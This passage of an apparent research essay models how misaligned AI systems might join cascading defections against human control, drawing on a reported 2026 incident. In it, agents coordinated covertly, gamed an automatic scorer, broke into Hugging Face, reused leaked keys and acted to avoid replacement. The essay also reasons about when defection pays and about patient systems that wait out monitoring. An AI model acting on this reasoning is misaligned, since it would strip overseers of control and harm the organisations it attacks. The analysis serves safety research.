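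### Why a system might refuse to join

A system with its own aims will join another system's defection only if it sees the defection, expects to gain if the defection succeeds, and trusts the other defectors to let it keep that gain. Systems with different aims may not meet the last two conditions, even if they can all see one another.

Suppose a defection succeeds with a probability equal to r, the share of systems taking part. A system that joins loses L if the attempt fails, and receives a fraction s of a prize G if it succeeds. Joining pays if rsG is greater than (1 − r)L, which gives the system a threshold of

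L / (L + sG).

If the prize is worth three times the loss, a system that fully shares the other defectors' aims (s = 1) has a threshold of 25%. The threshold rises to 40% for a system that expects half the prize and to 57% for one that expects a quarter. A system that expects none of the prize is a hold-out.

Let g be the share of followers that would still join despite their different aims. If the rest become hold-outs, F(x) changes to

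F(0) + g[F(x) − F(0)]

for every x below 1. The first term stays the same because an instigator doesn't need allies. In the bell-curve population with a mean threshold of 25% and a spread of 15 points, every system defects if all defections count equally. If 40% of the followers refuse to join, 61% of systems defect, and if 60% refuse, only 8% do. Different aims could therefore stop this cascade, but only if they put off about half of the followers.

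Researchers disagree about whether separately trained models would have such different aims. If developers mostly copy one another, as some researchers expect, misaligned systems could have similar aims. But developers also adapt models to very different tasks, which could make their aims differ. Similar aims don't guarantee cooperation, since two copies of a model that each want the same resource for themselves are rivals.

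### Following without an agreement

Systems with different aims may still all benefit from weaker human control, because it makes each of them harder to retrain or switch off. They could cooperate to weaken that control and come into conflict afterward, as wartime allies often do.

The agents in the July 2026 incident were in a mild version of this position. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents teamed up with others that had the same exercise, but dozens or hundreds of agents with different exercises worked together on the larger projects. They cooperated because they all wanted a general way to fool the automatic scorer.

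OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere. They also got in one another's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Some were too trusting. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to collaborate. If so, trust among agents may be partly a trained habit, and models from other developers could have it too.

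Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so they are weak evidence about systems with deeply different aims. But a system may not need to cooperate at all. Suppose it would gain b from breaking a rule, would lose c if caught, and is caught with probability 1 − r because people are busy with the other defectors. It gains from defecting when r is above

1 − b/c.

If b is three quarters of c, the threshold is again 25%, but this time the other defectors' aims don't matter, because the opportunist only needs those defectors to keep people busy.

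An episode on July 19 shows how one model can benefit from another's defection without any agreement between them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different internal model found key material and forging code that agents in the earlier incident had left in readable storage. They used both to regain administrator access. Both models were OpenAI's, but any agent that could reach the storage could have used the same material.

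A few opportunists can also connect groups that would otherwise ignore each other. Suppose the bell-curve population is split into two equal sides with different aims, and each system counts only defectors on its own side. Since only half of the defectors count for any system, the rule becomes

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)/2],

and the cascade stops at 8%. Now let a share q of the systems on each side be opportunists, which count every defector:

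r(t + 1) = qF[r(t)] + (1 − q)F[r(t)/2].

The cascade stops at 12% if 20% of the systems are opportunists, but reaches 95% if 25% are. This is because each opportunist that defects also counts as a defector on its own side and brings in systems that would never have followed the other side.

Different aims may even create instigators. A system may decide that waiting is too risky if it expects a rival to seize control first, or expects its operators to replace it with a system that has other aims. In the case where 60% of followers refuse to join, turning 5% of the population from hold-outs into instigators raises the final share that defects from 8% to 44%.

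The table summarises what each view implies for the bell-curve population.

| How systems treat others' defections | Thresholds and hold-outs | Effect on F | Final share that defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every defection counts | Unchanged | None | 100% |
| Different aims put off 60% of followers | Many more hold-outs | Lower everywhere above zero | 8% |
| Two sides ignore each other | Thresholds in effect double | F(r) becomes F(r/2) | 8% |
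| Two sides, but 25% are opportunists | Double for all but the opportunists | Between F(r/2) and F(r) | 95% |
| 60% put off, then 5% of systems become instigators through rivalry | Many hold-outs, but more thresholds at zero | Higher at zero, lower further up | 44% |

### Would a varied population give more warning?

The impatience that creates instigators also underlies the early-warning argument. Its supporters expect misaligned systems that are all alike to wait until they can defect together and win. No system needs to hurry, because any replacement would probably want much the same things. In a varied population, a misaligned system risks losing its chance to a rival, so it may act when the odds are poor, fail, and alert people to the danger.

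Critics reply that this assumes a sudden jump in ability, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate perfectly. If ability grows gradually, even identical systems should make clumsy attempts first, and people should catch some of those attempts. Researchers might also expose the misalignment before any system acts on it.

Defenders of the argument compare the systems to a mutinous crew. Sailors who plan to seize a ship keep quiet until they have enough support. This doesn't require a sudden jump in their abilities, only that they can judge their chances before they are strong enough to win. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress guarantees a failed takeover attempt, but it doesn't rule out smaller incidents, because a system can cheat or steal for some limited purpose without thinking about a takeover.

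The July incident was a warning of this smaller kind, so even a fairly uniform population can produce an obvious one. But these agents weren't waiting for the best moment to escape human control. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents discussed altering their own records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. We can therefore learn little from the incident about systems that deliberately hide from people.

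More models produce more first incidents, but some become disasters. With nine independent models, each with a 5% chance of being an instigator, there is a 37% chance of at least one instigator. In the eager majority described earlier, 35% of all cases are disasters, in which more than half of the systems defect, so only about 2% are smaller incidents that could serve as a warning. In the cautious majority, 7% are disasters and 30% are warnings, so warnings are less likely in the population at greater risk of disaster.

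Whether the warnings make up for the extra risk depends on how people respond to them. Suppose an organisation replaces all its models five times, and each generation is an independent draw. Suppose also that if people act on a warning, they fix the problem permanently. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster across the five generations.

| Population | People act on no warnings | On half of them | On all of them |
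|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Nine models, eager majority | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Nine models, eager minority | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Nine models, cautious majority | 30% | 22% | 17% |

If people act on every warning, nine models are safer than one in both populations where most first incidents stay small. If people act on half the warnings, nine models with a cautious majority are hardly safer than one. Warnings barely help when most of the models are eager.

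This comparison favours diversity because it assumes that copies of a single model always defect together, without warning. In practice, copies can behave differently, and an organisation might catch one misbehaving before the others do. The comparison also favours diversity by assuming that people fix the problem permanently.

### The race between spread and response

A warning can also help during a cascade if people restrict the remaining systems before they defect, for example by removing permissions or adding stricter instructions. Suppose these restrictions raise the threshold of every system that hasn't yet defected by the same amount.

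The smallest rise that works follows from the threshold rule. By period t, every system with a threshold up to r(t − 1) has defected. The next systems in line have thresholds just above that, but the share of defectors they now see is r(t). To stop them from joining, people must raise their thresholds by at least

r(t) − r(t − 1),

which is how much the cascade grew in the latest period. For the bell-curve population with a mean of 25% and a spread of 15 points, this gives:

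| People respond after period | Share that has defected | Rise in thresholds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 points |
| 2 | 9% | 4 points |
| 3 | 14% | 5 points |
| 4 | 23% | 9 points |
| 5 | 46% | 22 points |
| 6 | 92% | 46 points |

For the first three periods, a modest restriction is enough to stop the cascade. Two periods later, the restriction must be more than four times as strong, and nearly half of the systems have already defected. Restrictions imposed after the cascade finishes affect only the systems that didn't defect, which may be the only ones people can still rely on to help them recover.

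Variety among systems can give people more time to respond. In the slow cascade at a spread of 12.5 points, they could stop the defection by raising every threshold by half a point when it is near 6%. If the systems are copies that all follow the first defector, people have only one period to act. The extra time helps only if somebody recognises the incident for what it is. Systems that learn of restrictions in advance may also defect sooner, because they expect to lose their chance.

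### How quickly people responded in 2026

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents. The dates below come from its two accounts of August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network | Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it needn't stop |
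| July 5 to 7 | Had already overloaded the software service that held their messages | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known flaw and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Built a new message board by a different method | |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
| July 19 to 20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and linked its agents to Hugging Face |

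OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to connect its agents to an attack on another company. The people who responded on June 27 knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't understand this. They treated the problem as a security fault. Their repair cleared the old messages, but the agents had a new board running a day after the tests resumed.

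The attack spread much faster than people responded, and the cascade finished before OpenAI's decisive alert. Most of the agents on the board joined on July 11, and the alert came eight days later.

Even a company that acts quickly and controls every copy of a model can take days to find them all. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21, a day after discovering it. It reported that all work with the model family was shut down by July 23, but it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29.

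Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed the release of Astra, its next model. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

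Several of OpenAI's changes correspond to parts of the threshold model. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which should mean fewer instigators. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which should raise followers' thresholds. Stronger isolation between agents reduces how many neighbours each one can influence.

OpenAI also extended automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It now expects staff to pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to stop it. But OpenAI improved these monitors using lessons from the incident, so they may be worse at catching an unfamiliar one.

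Instructions may raise thresholds faster than retraining would. In preliminary experiments with the same cybersecurity tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. An operator could give such instructions to every agent at once, but they might work less well on an agent that hundreds of peers are already urging to join an attack.

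These measures cover one developer's models. A warning raises thresholds across a mixed population only if the developers of the least cautious models also respond to it. Otherwise, the cautious models become more cautious, but the models most likely to start a cascade or join it early don't change.

### What other systems can learn from a defection

A visible defection also shows other systems what is possible. In July, agents repeated one another's methods for getting data out of Hugging Face and shared the passwords they found. Some of the learning may also have happened in training. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, and training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents. Deleting the messages couldn't undo any such learning. Later models could also learn from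 published accounts of the incident if those accounts are in their training text.

Suppose systems learn from a first incident that defection can work, and every remaining threshold falls by 4 points. In a population whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25% and a spread of 10 points, defection normally stops at 1%. After the fall, the next incident would become a global cascade. Any restriction would have to offset this fall as well as the cascade's own growth.

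Systems might instead learn that defectors get caught. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the model responsible and locked its weights away. A merely suggestible system might become more cautious if it learned of this, but one with hidden aims might decide to wait until it is surer of winning. People also remove impatient systems first, since those reveal themselves. Each warning that people act on could therefore leave fewer instigators but a larger proportion of patient systems, and the next warning might come later or not at all.
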